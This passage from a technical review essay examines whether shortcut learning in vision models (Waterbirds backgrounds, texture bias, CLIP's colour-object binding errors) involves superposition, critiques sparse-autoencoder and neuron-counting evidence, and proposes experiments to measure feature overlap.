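A researcher then looked at the ten most promising components for each class. One component of "hummingbird" represented bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of that class's training images. Four ImageNet networks labelled photographs of a feeder with no hummingbird as "hummingbird", and some photographs of bees on a feeder got the same label. The team found 322 such features in 233 classes.

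To remove a shortcut, they subtracted its component's contribution from the score whenever that contribution was positive. This required no retraining and reduced the networks' reliance on the shortcuts with a negligible effect on test accuracy.

The analysis always produces perpendicular components, even if the network's own features overlap. Isolating and removing a shortcut this way is therefore not evidence for or against the shortcut having been in superposition.

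### When the autoencoder creates the overlap

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that an autoencoder can by itself produce a unit that responds to both waterbirds and water, so finding such a unit is not direct evidence that the network mixes the two.

They made artificial data from five features in 20 dimensions, with all five directions at right angles to each other. Each feature was present 40% of the time, so an average of two were present at once. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. An autoencoder that used an average of two units per input learned all five directions perfectly. They then started a second autoencoder from this correct solution but limited it to 1.8 units per input. It moved away from the solution, and the units for the other four features each mixed in some of the feature they were correlated with. When they made the correlations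 negative, the units mixed in a negative amount of that feature instead.

This happens because mixing helps an autoencoder with too few active units to rebuild its input. In a larger test, with 50 features and 11 present on average, the autoencoder could use only five units per input. The trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true directions. Judging autoencoders by reconstruction error alone would therefore favour the wrong one. Allowing too many active units also caused mixing, although many units were still correct.

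Birds and backgrounds are a natural case for this kind of mixing because they are strongly correlated. Suppose a network stores water along (1, 0) and waterbird shape along (0, 1), adds the two readouts to get a score, and answers "waterbird" when the score is above 0.5. An autoencoder that can use only one unit for both would do best with a direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71). For a landbird on water, the network's activity is (1, 0), and the unit contributes (0.5, 0.5). Deleting that contribution leaves (0.5, −0.5), so the score falls from 1 to 0 and the error disappears.

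But for a waterbird on land, the activity goes from (0, 1) to (−0.5, 0.5). The score again falls from 1 to 0, and the network now classifies the waterbird as a landbird. Water and shape have a dot product of 0 in the network and overlap only in the autoencoder, but someone who deleted a "water" unit and saw the shape readout fall by half might conclude that they overlap in the network. Only a measurement that doesn't depend on the autoencoder can distinguish this case from one in which the network itself merges correlated features.

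It's unclear how far this affects the Waterbirds studies, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested artificial data and language models, not image networks. In Joseph and colleagues' experiment, autoencoders limited to 64 active units raised worst-group accuracy to at most 30.84%, compared with 36.6% for a type that often had hundreds of active units. We would expect a difference like this if 64 was too few, but the two types were also trained differently.

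Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a check that doesn't require knowing the true features. If units contain parts of the same features, their directions should be more similar, so the average similarity between pairs of units should be lowest near the right number of active units. This was true in the artificial data, but in one of the language models the average was almost flat over a wide range, and they recommend the check mainly for ruling out numbers that are clearly wrong.

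### Units that look right but do little

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether units with a clear visual meaning affect a classifier's answers. He fitted an autoencoder to a late layer of a network that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. He picked eight units that seemed to represent parts such as landing gear, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each unit, he used the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly.

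Silencing a unit across the whole image didn't change any predictions. It lowered the score of the correct class by an average of 0.098, after allowing for the autoencoder's reconstruction error. But blurring the part of the image where the unit was most active, along with the area around it, lowered the score by 4.5 and changed 22% of predictions. Blurring a random area of the same size changed 4.5% of predictions.

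The units therefore marked parts of the image that mattered, but no single unit was decisive. Blurring the area around a wheel removes much more than one feature, and the network may spread its evidence over many units. The study covers only one network and eight hand-picked units, but it shows why the images that activate a unit aren't enough to establish its role. For Waterbirds, silencing a single water unit could likewise leave the answers unchanged even if the network relied heavily on water. Joseph and colleagues avoided this particular problem by silencing units in groups, as did Ahsan and colleagues.

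A unit can also match a feature's direction without responding to that feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy model that stored 22 features in eight dimensions and fitted a sparse autoencoder to it. Every feature had a closely matching unit, but two of these units were never active when their feature was present by itself, even though the directions matched almost perfectly apart from their sign. In both cases, the model had stored two features in opposite directions, and the autoencoder had a single unit for both that responded to only one of them. Silencing the unit had no effect on the other feature.

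Bal also tested a published autoencoder for GPT-2, a small language model. Only seven of 83 concepts had a closely matching unit, and one of those seven units was never active for its concept. Seven units are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

The problem could easily arise with Waterbirds, where every image has either a water or a land background. If a classifier stored water and land in opposite directions, as toy models tend to do with features that never occur together, an autoencoder might represent both with a single unit that was active only on land. A researcher who matched the water direction to this unit and silenced the unit would see no change on images with water, and might wrongly conclude that the network ignored water.

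### What would show that a shortcut is in superposition?

To show that a background shortcut is in superposition, researchers would need to measure the overlap without relying on an autoencoder. Waterbirds suits this because its images are composites. Researchers could paste the same bird onto many water and land backgrounds and average the difference in a layer's activity between the two. This would give a direction for water that doesn't include the bird's shape. They could find directions for other features in the same way, such as the glassy sheen in the small network above, and calculate the dot products between the directions.

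The result would have to be compared with chance, since two random directions in ResNet-50's 2,048-dimensional layer typically have a dot product of about 0.02. A decoder would also have to distinguish water from sheen in that layer, since otherwise the network may have just one feature for both.

Researchers would then have to intervene on the shortcut. They could subtract the water direction $v_w$ from the activity $h$ in proportion to how strongly it is present:

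$$h' = h - (v_w^\top h)\,v_w.$$

If the network relies on water, subtracting the water direction should reduce its errors on landbirds on water. Subtracting the same amount of a random direction should make little difference.

Finally, they would need to measure side effects on the features that overlap with water. For a feature with direction $v_j$, the subtraction changes the readout to

$$v_j^\top h' = v_j^\top h - (v_j^\top v_w)(v_w^\top h).$$

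The readout falls by 0.6 when the dot product is 0.6 and water has strength 1, and doesn't change when the dot product is 0. This is true of any vectors, so confirming it within the layer would prove nothing about the network. We would learn about the network by testing whether its answers change in the same pattern.

For example, researchers could add sheen to pictures of landbirds on land and measure how much the waterbird score rises, before and after removing the water direction. If sheen affects the score only by disturbing the water readout, its effect should disappear after the removal. If sheen is a shortcut in its own right, much of its effect should remain. Repeating this for many features would show whether those that overlap more with water lose more of their effect.

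Neither Joseph and colleagues nor Ahsan and colleagues measured such overlaps or side effects. They reported accuracy by group, which can improve whether or not the background was in superposition. The full test would also be harder than it sounds, because "water" is probably not a single feature. The average difference between a lake and a forest includes blue colour, ripples, a horizon and the absence of trees, and a network might store each in a different direction.

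## Texture bias: which cue a classifier uses and how the cue is stored

Texture bias is a tendency to classify by local surface pattern where people would go by shape. Texture is harder to isolate than background, since researchers can cut a bird out of a photograph and paste it onto a new background but can't so easily separate an animal from its fur. Texture bias is probably the best-known example of shortcut learning in vision, although later experiments have cast doubt on how strong it is. Researchers know much less about how networks store texture.

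### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures in which shape and texture pointed to different classes. In their best-known picture, a cat has the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

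The full test had 1,280 such pictures in 16 everyday categories. The team built them only from pictures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly. People saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then clicked one of 16 icons. Many of the pictures were hard to recognise, so answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture were common. Among answers that matched one of the two, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

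To test whether the bias came from the training data, the team repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet classified by shape 81% of the time, so the network's design doesn't make texture bias inevitable.

A network can do well on ordinary ImageNet by learning only local patterns. BagNet-9, a variant of ResNet-50 that sees only patches of up to 9 by 9 pixels, had the right label among its top five answers for 70% of ImageNet photographs. When the researchers trained and tested it on Stylized-ImageNet, its top-five accuracy was only 10%. They suggested that networks trained on ImageNet may be taking a "shortcut" through texture.

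### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that a forced choice between two cues shows which one wins, not how much a network needs either. They also found problems with the pictures and the procedure:

- The "texture" often included colour and pieces of shape. Some of the original texture images for manufactured objects showed many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles.
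- Style transfer painted the texture over the background as well as the object, which gave the texture class more of the image.
- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They smoothed away texture with a filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting photographs to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs under these conditions.

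| Share of original accuracy kept | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
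| CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Disrupting local shape did the most damage to every network in the table. Shuffling tiles should do little harm to a classifier that uses only texture, because each tile keeps its texture. The fall to 27.6% is therefore good evidence that the basic ResNet-50 uses more than texture, although the artificial edges between tiles may have caused some of the drop. Modern training removed much of this weakness, and CLIP came close to the human results.

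The columns aren't directly comparable because the treatments differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The 20% loss from smoothing may understate how much the basic ResNet-50 depends on texture. A stronger filter would have removed more texture, but also more shape.

The two tests can give different results for the same network, and both can be correct. Suppose a network adds 0.6 to a class's score when the texture matches that class and 0.5 when the shape does, then picks the class with the highest score. It always labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant", so the cue-conflict test would show a complete texture bias. But it still labels an ordinary photograph of a cat "cat" if we remove either the texture (leaving a score of 0.5) or the shape (leaving 0.6).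 The suppression test would show no reliance on either cue, because each is enough by itself.

Removing two cues at once would expose this redundancy. When Burgert and colleagues did this, accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture, and very low with only colour. This supports their view that shape matters more to these networks, though the same caveat about unequal treatments applies.

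Part of the disagreement is about what "texture" means. The creases in elephant skin are texture when seen as a repeating pattern, but each crease is also a short contour. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the original test may have detected a reliance on local shape.

### Texture reliability during training

The Stylized-ImageNet result compared two extremes, one in which texture was a good guide to the label and one in which it was useless. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested points in between. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own artificial texture and blended one texture into every picture. With probability $p$ it was the texture of the correct class, and otherwise it came from one of the other classes. With $K$ classes, the texture then carries

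$$I = p\,\log_2(Kp) + (1-p)\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{K(1-p)}{K-1}\right)$$

bits of information about the label. For ten classes, that is 0 bits at $p = 0.1$, about 1.7 at $p = 0.75$ and 3.3 at $p = 1$.

In one experiment, they kept pretrained networks fixed and trained only a simple classifier on the networks' outputs. They then tested it on pictures whose texture belonged to the wrong class. The figures are averages over six pretrained networks and raw pixels:

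| Reliability of the texture in training | Answers matching the object | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.1$ | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| $p = 0.75$ | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| $p = 1$ | 11.4% | 85.5% |

The two steps add similar amounts of information, but the second does far more damage. This fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's finding that a shortcut suppresses the harder cue most strongly when the correlation is nearly perfect. Degrading the training pictures didn't help as long as the texture still predicted the label.

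Park and colleagues also trained whole networks to test whether early experience with an unreliable texture would protect them later. At first it did, with networks trained at $p = 0.1$ following the texture on 6.8% of conflicting pictures, compared with 74.7% for those trained at $p = 0.75$. But after a single pass through new training data in which texture strongly predicted the class, the $p = 0.1$ networks followed it 82.7% of the time. After 48 passes, every network followed it every time. The title's emphasis on *early* reliability therefore needs qualifying, because later training can quickly undo its effect. The textures were also artificial overlays, which may be easier to learn than fur or bark.

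### When texture is the right cue

Texture is a shortcut only relative to a task. In the cue-conflict test, the experimenters told people there was no right or wrong answer. Calling "elephant" a mistake for an image with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin assumes the task is to name the object by its shape. For someone sorting samples of hide, "elephant" would be the right answer.

When Burgert and colleagues applied their suppression test to satellite and aerial images, networks depended on texture much more than they did for everyday photographs. Fields and housing often differ more in fine pattern than in outline. On medical images, networks tended to depend most on colour.

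In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts in tasks such as classifying tissue samples, textiles and types of ground. They used a transform that represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves capture gradual changes across the image, such as shading, and high-frequency waves capture fine detail. The networks got most of their accuracy from a few low-frequency components, even though fine detail was a better guide to the label.

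The team then removed low-frequency components from all the images and trained new networks from scratch. Accuracy rose by up to 10% on ordinary test images and by up to 40% on images with artificial fog. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, ordinary accuracy rose by only 0.6%. So in the texture tasks, texture was the core feature and gradual shading was the shortcut. Pretrained general-purpose models could have the same problem, though large ones sometimes avoided it.

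Şirin and colleagues' definition of "shortcut" is broader than the narrow sense because it includes cues that lower accuracy even on ordinary test images. The fog results also fit the narrow sense, since fog changes the gradual shading the networks relied on.

### The same behaviour with different storage

These experiments measure how much a network's answers depend on a cue. They don't show whether the cue's direction overlaps with other directions, because two networks can behave identically but store the cue differently.

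Two networks can give every image the same elephant score but store texture and shape differently. Suppose the network that adds 0.6 for a matching texture and 0.5 for a matching shape stores elephant texture along (1, 0) and elephant shape along (0, 1). It computes the elephant score as the dot product of the layer's activity with (0.6, 0.5). A second network stores texture along (1, 0) but shape along (0.6, 0.8), so the two directions have a dot product of 0.6. If it uses (0.6, 0.175) to compute the score, texture still adds 0.6, and shape adds 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.175 = 0.5. If the networks' other scores also match, no test that only changes images and records answers can distinguish them.

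So how strongly a classifier relies on texture isn't evidence for or against texture being in superposition. Determining whether it is requires looking inside the network.

### What researchers have found about storage

The best-known example of superposition in an image network involves cars, not textures. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced connections between neurons in InceptionV1. A neuron in one of the later layers detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no equivalent neuron, and the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

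Suppose, to simplify, that four neurons each detect one kind of dog and a car activates all four equally. The car direction is then (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a dot product of 0.5 with each dog direction. A later layer can still recognise a car from the joint activity of all four neurons, provided the picture doesn't also contain dogs, a condition Olah and colleagues also give.

The network had a clean car detector and then mixed it with other features, so the mixing wasn't due to a failure to tell cars from dogs. But the essay gives no measured dot products, and the real dog features may not lie exactly along single neurons. It also doesn't test whether an image of a dog in a car causes mistakes.

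Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found a result more directly related to texture. One neuron in an early layer responds to the boundaries of objects, especially when there is fur on one side. The autoencoder split this neuron's response into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. This suggests that the network represents fur boundaries separately from boundaries in general, even though both involve the same neuron.

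It doesn't show that the two directions overlap, since a rotation could also make them share a neuron, and the autoencoder can split or mix features. This is hard to judge. In another of Gorton's examples, a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations split into two single-curve features and a third that still responded to both. When she trained autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity, the third feature weakened and the other two grew, so the third may have been an artifact of the method.

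She called the work a "very early report". She first trained autoencoders on single branches of the network, which process the same input in parallel, but later found that many features were spread across branches. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), gives examples of features in superposition across layers as well. Measuring overlap within one branch or layer could therefore miss part of a feature.

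Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how much of a layer encodes shape and how much encodes texture. They repainted photographs to make pairs with the same shape but different textures, and pairs with the same texture but different objects. If a neuron's activity is strongly correlated across pairs that share a shape, the neuron probably carries information about shape. They added up these correlations over all 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's last stage and converted the totals into a number of dimensions for each cue.

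A network trained on ImageNet had an estimated 349 dimensions for shape, 692 for texture and 1,007 for everything else. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, it had an estimated 536 for shape and 477 for texture. So the network's storage shifted from texture toward shape, as its answers did.

These numbers can't reveal superposition, because the conversion forces the three estimates to add up to 2,048. If every neuron responded to both shape and texture, the method would still divide the layer into separate shares. The absolute numbers also depend on choices in the method, so comparisons between networks are more meaningful.

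Islam and colleagues also tested how much shape they could recover from the fixed ImageNet network. They trained a small decoder on its last stage to mark which pixels belonged to an object. On a scale where 100 is a perfect outline, it scored 79.8, compared with 58.0 using an untrained network and 82.2 when they trained the whole network for the task. A network can therefore classify mostly by texture in the cue-conflict test and still store most of an object's outline, much as the bird classifiers stored shape but gave it too little weight.

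With a simpler decoder, removing the 300 neurons most associated with shape lowered the outline score from 70.6 to 61.6, but removing 300 neurons associated with neither cue lowered it almost as much, to 62.9. Information about outlines therefore seems to be spread widely over the layer, which is compatible with superposition but doesn't require it.

Park and colleagues' newer experiments on handwritten digits suggest the same thing. Texture was easy to decode from all ten kinds of representation they tested, while the ease of decoding shape varied a lot. Where shape was easier to decode, classifiers trained with an unreliable texture did better on images whose shape and texture conflicted.

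None of the studies cited here measured both how much a model relied on a texture and how much that texture's direction overlapped with other features. The closest link is that GoogLeNet, used in the cue-conflict test, has the same architecture as InceptionV1. This architecture can be biased toward texture and probably stores some features in superposition, but we don't know whether those features include the textures it relies on.

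### An experiment that would measure both

Researchers could combine Park and colleagues' textures with the narrow layers that Stevinson and colleagues put into vision transformers. They would train networks with every combination of several texture reliabilities, say from $p = 0.1$ to $p = 1$, and several layer widths, repeating each with several random starting points.

In each network, they would measure reliance by how often the answer followed a conflicting texture and by how much accuracy changed without the texture. They would measure overlap in the narrow layer. To find the texture and object directions, they would use the method described above for water backgrounds, changing one cue while keeping the other fixed and averaging the difference in activity. They would need to compare the dot products with chance at each width, since random directions overlap more in narrow layers. To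 rule out merging, they would also have to show that a decoder can recover both texture and object separately when the two conflict in an image.

The networks trained at $p = 0.1$ would be especially useful, because there the texture carries no information about the label, so learning it as a shortcut wouldn't help the network predict the label. In Park and colleagues' fixed networks at $p = 0.1$, 43.1% of answers on conflicting pictures were wrong. If these errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive 4.8% of answers, which is close to the 4.9% that matched the texture. The texture therefore didn't pull answers towards its own class. But accuracy was 65.9% with the texture removed and 56.9% with a conflicting one, so the conflicting texture still did some harm. It may have interfered with the readout of the object or simply hidden part of the picture. If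 widening the layer reduced the harm along with the overlap, that would favour interference.

If shortcut learning is enough to explain the bias, networks of every width should rely more on texture as its reliability $p$ increases. The toy models suggest that a narrow layer and a strong correlation together also push texture and object directions closer or merge them. In that case, reliance on texture should rise more steeply with $p$ in narrow networks than in wide ones, and the measured overlap should rise with it. If reliance rose just as steeply but overlap stayed near chance, the network would have a texture shortcut without storing it in superposition with the object features.

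Narrow layers would also lower accuracy for ordinary reasons, so the comparison should use widths at which the networks classify pictures without added textures about equally well. Weight decay should stay the same throughout, and researchers should check how many dimensions each network uses, because a wide layer's activity can still occupy only a few.

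## CLIP's confusion of which colour belongs to which object

CLIP has two encoders, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The cosine similarity of the two vectors measures how well the image and caption match. OpenAI trained the encoders on large batches of captioned images from the web, raising each image's similarity to its own caption and lowering its similarity to the other captions in the batch.

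CLIP is good at detecting colours and shapes but poor at telling which colour belongs to which shape, an ability that researchers call binding. It can therefore match a picture of a red square and a green circle to the caption "a green square". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested CLIP on pictures of two objects, pairing each picture with a correct caption and one that swapped the objects' attributes. Guessing would pick the correct caption 50% of the time. CLIP chose it 58% of the time on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of coloured blocks and balls, and 50% of the time on a set of rendered animals.

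CLIP could confuse which colour belongs to which object even if its features didn't overlap. Suppose the directions for red, green, square and circle have length one and are at right angles to each other, and CLIP's image and text encoders add up the directions of everything present. A picture of a red square and a green circle then has the vector red + green + square + circle. Its dot product with the text vector for "green square" is 2, the same as for "red square". A picture of a green square and a red circle has the same vector, so the pairing can't be recovered from it, even though each colour and shape can be read out perfectly.

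We can also count combinations of colour and shape as features. With all combinations scaled to length one, "green square" has a dot product of 0.5 with "red square" and 0.5 with "green circle". By the readout formula in the first section, a red square and a green circle together give a green-square readout of 1, the same as a real green square. The binding error therefore involves a lot of interference between combinations, even though there is none between colours and shapes. This still isn't superposition in these pictures, because both pairings have the same vector and no decoder can recover the combinations from it. A claim that superposition causes the error therefore needs to specify which features it refers to.

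### Captions as unordered sets of words

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, explained the error as a shortcut. They built a test of 28,748 cases, each pairing a real photograph with a correct and an incorrect caption, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose the correct caption 62% of the time. Three other models scored 73%, 87% and 88%.

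To find out why standard benchmarks had missed this weakness, they shuffled the words in every caption and measured how well models could still match captions to images. In another version, they shuffled pieces of the images instead. Most models did only slightly worse, which showed that a model can do well on these benchmarks without using the arrangement of words or objects. CLIP is trained on the same matching task at a larger scale, and the team argued that ignoring the arrangement is "a valid shortcut strategy".

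CLIP's confusion of colours and objects is shortcut learning in the narrow sense. In training, the presence of the right words in a caption predicts a match, because other captions in the batch rarely contain the same words with the colours and objects paired differently. This cue fails when someone adds a caption that swaps the colours.

The shuffling experiment tested models that were already trained, so it doesn't show that the shortcut caused the weakness. Changing the training is a better test. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further on batches that included captions with their words reordered and similar images. Koishigarina and colleagues later compared the resulting model, NegCLIP, with the original. Accuracy rose from 63% to 71% on the attribute test, from 60% to 91% on a test of word order, and from 63% to 81% on a test of relations, such as whether the horse is eating the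 grass or the grass is eating the horse.

These gains support the shortcut explanation, but scores on attributes improved least. A model can also do well on the word-order test by preferring captions that read naturally, whatever the picture shows, and training on scrambled captions could teach it to do that. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that NegCLIP did no better than CLIP on a binding test with CLEVR-style objects. NegCLIP scored 21.8% and CLIP 22.2%, both below the 25% expected from guessing.

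*No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that binding improves when the training objective centres on individual concepts, even without added reordered captions. The reported improvement covers both the vectors for parts of an image and the single vector for the whole image. This also suggests that CLIP's weakness depends on what its training rewards.

### Counting the features that neurons respond to

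In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni propose that superposition causes this confusion. They made 500 simple pictures with one to five objects each. The objects' five shapes, six colours and five positions gave 16 features. They recorded 24,576 neurons in the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the larger versions of CLIP.

For each neuron, they took the 30 pictures that activated it most and counted how often each feature appeared. The neuron's affinity for a feature is that feature's share of the total count. They kept the 1,000 most selective neurons, meaning those whose affinities were concentrated on the fewest features. One neuron they describe responded to squares, circles and the colour pink.

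They then gave each pair of features a sharing score,

$$S(f_1,f_2)=\sum_{i=1}^{1000}\frac{a^{(i)}_{f_1}+a^{(i)}_{f_2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{16}a^{(i)}_{f_j}},$$

where $a^{(i)}_{f}$ is neuron $i$'s affinity for feature $f$. To measure errors, they averaged CLIP's image vectors for each feature and counted how often an image's vector was closest to the average for the wrong feature. Pairs with higher sharing scores had more of these errors. The team calls the correlation weak, though their conclusion describes superposition as a key bottleneck for binding.

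The score is meant to measure how much the same neurons respond to both features, but the formula doesn't do that. Each neuron's affinities add up to 1, so $S$ is the total affinity for the first feature plus the total affinity for the second. With only two neurons, the score for red and square is 2 whether one neuron responds only to red and the other only to squares, or both respond half to red and half to squares. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the features share any neurons. Even if it did, shared neurons wouldn't prove that the features' directions overlap, as the rotated cat and car features showed.

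The score also depends on how common a feature is in the pictures. There are five shapes but six colours, so each shape appears more often than each colour. Even if every neuron's top pictures were chosen at random, a pair of shapes would score about 133 and a pair of colours about 111. If CLIP is also worse at distinguishing shapes than colours, scores and errors would rise together for a reason unrelated to superposition.

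The errors aren't binding errors either. A red square with a green circle has the same colours and shapes as a green square with a red circle, so a measure that treats each feature separately can't detect a swap. The measure also uses no captions, although CLIP's failure is in matching images to captions. The team examined captions in a separate analysis, using heatmaps to show which parts of an image affected the match. For "a green square", the heatmap highlighted both a red square and a green circle. This is consistent with a model that matches colour and shape separately, but it doesn't show why the model would do so.

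Aravindan and colleagues also didn't test whether changing something inside the network would change the errors. One of their selective neurons responds to both circles and pentagons, which look alike. Visual similarity could cause both the shared response and the confusion, and so could two features often appearing together in CLIP's training images.

### Binding information that captions don't reach

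Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether CLIP's vectors contain information about which colour belongs to which object. For each kind of object, they trained a linear probe to predict the object's colour from the vector of a two-object scene. They then tested the probes on scenes with colour-object pairings that weren't in the probes' training data. On CLEVR, the probes were right 96% of the time from image vectors and 100% from text vectors, compared with 12% for guessing.

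A high probe score alone is weak evidence that an encoder links attributes to objects. Encoders trained to identify which attributes were present, but not which objects had them, still gave probe scores of 66% from images and 85% from text. CLIP's higher scores suggest that it encodes more about the pairings than these encoders did, but not that it uses this information when matching captions.

Their second experiment is more convincing. They left both encoders unchanged and multiplied each text vector by a single matrix, which they trained on correct and swapped captions. On the CLEVR test pictures, CLIP then chose the correct caption of the two 95% of the time, up from 58%. If the image encoder had merged the two pairings, no change to the text vectors could have produced this result.

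Like retraining the last layer of a bird classifier, this result suggests that compression doesn't destroy the information, at least for these scenes, but it doesn't rule out overlapping directions.

Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that training gave the two encoders no incentive to represent pairings in the same way. The probes offer some support for this. Their directions for images and text had a cosine similarity of only 0.20 on CLEVR, and multiplying the text vectors by the matrix raised this to 0.75.

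The matrix helped much less on real photographs, raising accuracy on the attribute test from 63% to 69%. The image encoder may lose more of the pairing between attributes and objects when it processes real scenes. Even on CLEVR, probe accuracy for images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. This decline could come from interference, since more objects mean more active features, or from objects hiding one another.

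A study of left and right shows that both kinds of failure can occur. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) tested ten encoders on clean photographs of two objects. A probe could tell which object was on the left 77% to 99% of the time, using the part of the image vector that changes sign when the photograph is mirrored. Matching the photographs to ordinary captions did no better than chance. Searching a million captions for ones that would work still left nine of the ten encoders near chance.

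On cluttered photographs, however, probes on the whole-image vector were also close to chance. A calculation using the encoder's separate vectors for small image patches was still 72% to 75% accurate on a selection of these photographs. In those cases, the encoder had lost the information when it combined the patches into one vector. We would need a separate test to find out whether the same happens to colours in crowded scenes.

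### Can a single vector record the pairings?

Kang and colleagues argue that the problem lies in CLIP's geometry and that no training could fully solve it. They try to prove that no space of this kind can represent both the contents of an image and the pairing of attributes with objects. In their argument, a picture of two objects must have a vector proportional to the sum of the two objects' vectors, and adding an attribute must shift an object's vector slightly towards the attribute's text vector. Let $x$ and $y$ be the vectors for a car and a ball, and $a$ and $b$ the text vectors for red and black. Up to scaling, a red car with a black ball then has the vector

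$$[(1-\delta)x+pa]+[(1-\delta)y+qb],$$

where $\delta$, $p$ and $q$ are small numbers. A black car with a red ball gives the same sum in a different order.

The paper uses "superposition" to mean such a sum, not a space that holds more features than dimensions. Its proof assumes that there are no more kinds of object than dimensions. If the proof is right, it supports a geometric explanation of the binding error, but not one that depends on having more features than dimensions.

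The proof relies on assumptions beyond its starting conditions. One condition is that a picture of a car and a ball should match "car" better than the name of an absent object. Many vectors satisfy this, but the proof allows only the one that satisfies it best. It also assumes that red shifts the car's vector and the ball's vector in the same way. The result extends to small random deviations from this, but a consistent difference in how red shifts the two vectors would be enough to tell the two pairings of colour and object apart.

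Multiplying features can create such a difference. Suppose red and square each have the vector (1, 1), and green and circle each have (1, −1). If we multiply each object's colour and shape vectors entry by entry, a red square and a green circle each give (1, 1), for a total of (2, 2). A green square and a red circle each give (1, −1), for a total of (2, −2). If we append the two numbers in the total to the earlier vector of colours and shapes, the result shows both which features are present and how they are paired.

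Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found evidence that trained models can do something similar. They trained small CLIP-style models on synthetic scenes and tested them only on combinations missing from the training data. The largest setting had 125,000 possible objects, each combining three properties that could take 50 values, and the models had 512-dimensional vectors. When the share of objects seen in training rose from 30% to 40%, recognition of new objects jumped from below chance to nearly perfect. Across about 500 models, a formula that multiplied features was most accurate at predicting the vectors of those that handled new combinations best.

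These models compare images and captions by cosine similarity, as CLIP does, so that comparison doesn't make binding impossible. Having far more combinations than dimensions doesn't make it impossible either. But most of the experiments used lists of symbols instead of pictures, and all the scenes were synthetic. In such a small world, a training batch is also much more likely to contain the same features in different combinations, so the models had more pressure to learn the pairings.

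CLIP's image vectors contain not only a sum of colours and shapes but also parts specific to particular combinations of them, contrary to the strict assumption in the proof by Kang and colleagues. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the average vectors for the colours and shapes in a scene, probes could no longer recover the individual features but could still identify the objects 85% of the time. When they subtracted the average vectors for the whole objects instead, accuracy fell to 1%.

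Those parts don't seem to follow a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained networks to predict CLIP's vectors from lists of colours and shapes. For combinations left out of training, the predicted image vectors identified the right objects less than 20% of the time. Small networks did much better on the vectors of the synthetic models that had learned to bind. Uselis and colleagues suggest that CLIP's two encoders have each learned combinations case by case, which would explain why their vectors don't match for new ones.

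Kang and colleagues propose comparing every word with every patch of the image and training a small network to score the resulting grid. On the CLEVR-style test, this raised accuracy from 20.2% to 39.9%. But they trained the scoring network on pairs of correct and incorrect captions, so the improvement could come from the extra detail, the different training or both. They also claim that transforming CLIP's existing vectors can't help, which is hard to reconcile with the 95% that Koishigarina and colleagues reached with one matrix. That matrix slightly reduced accuracy on single-object classification, so there may be a trade-off, but a much milder one than the proof implies.

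### Overlapping concept vectors in newer models

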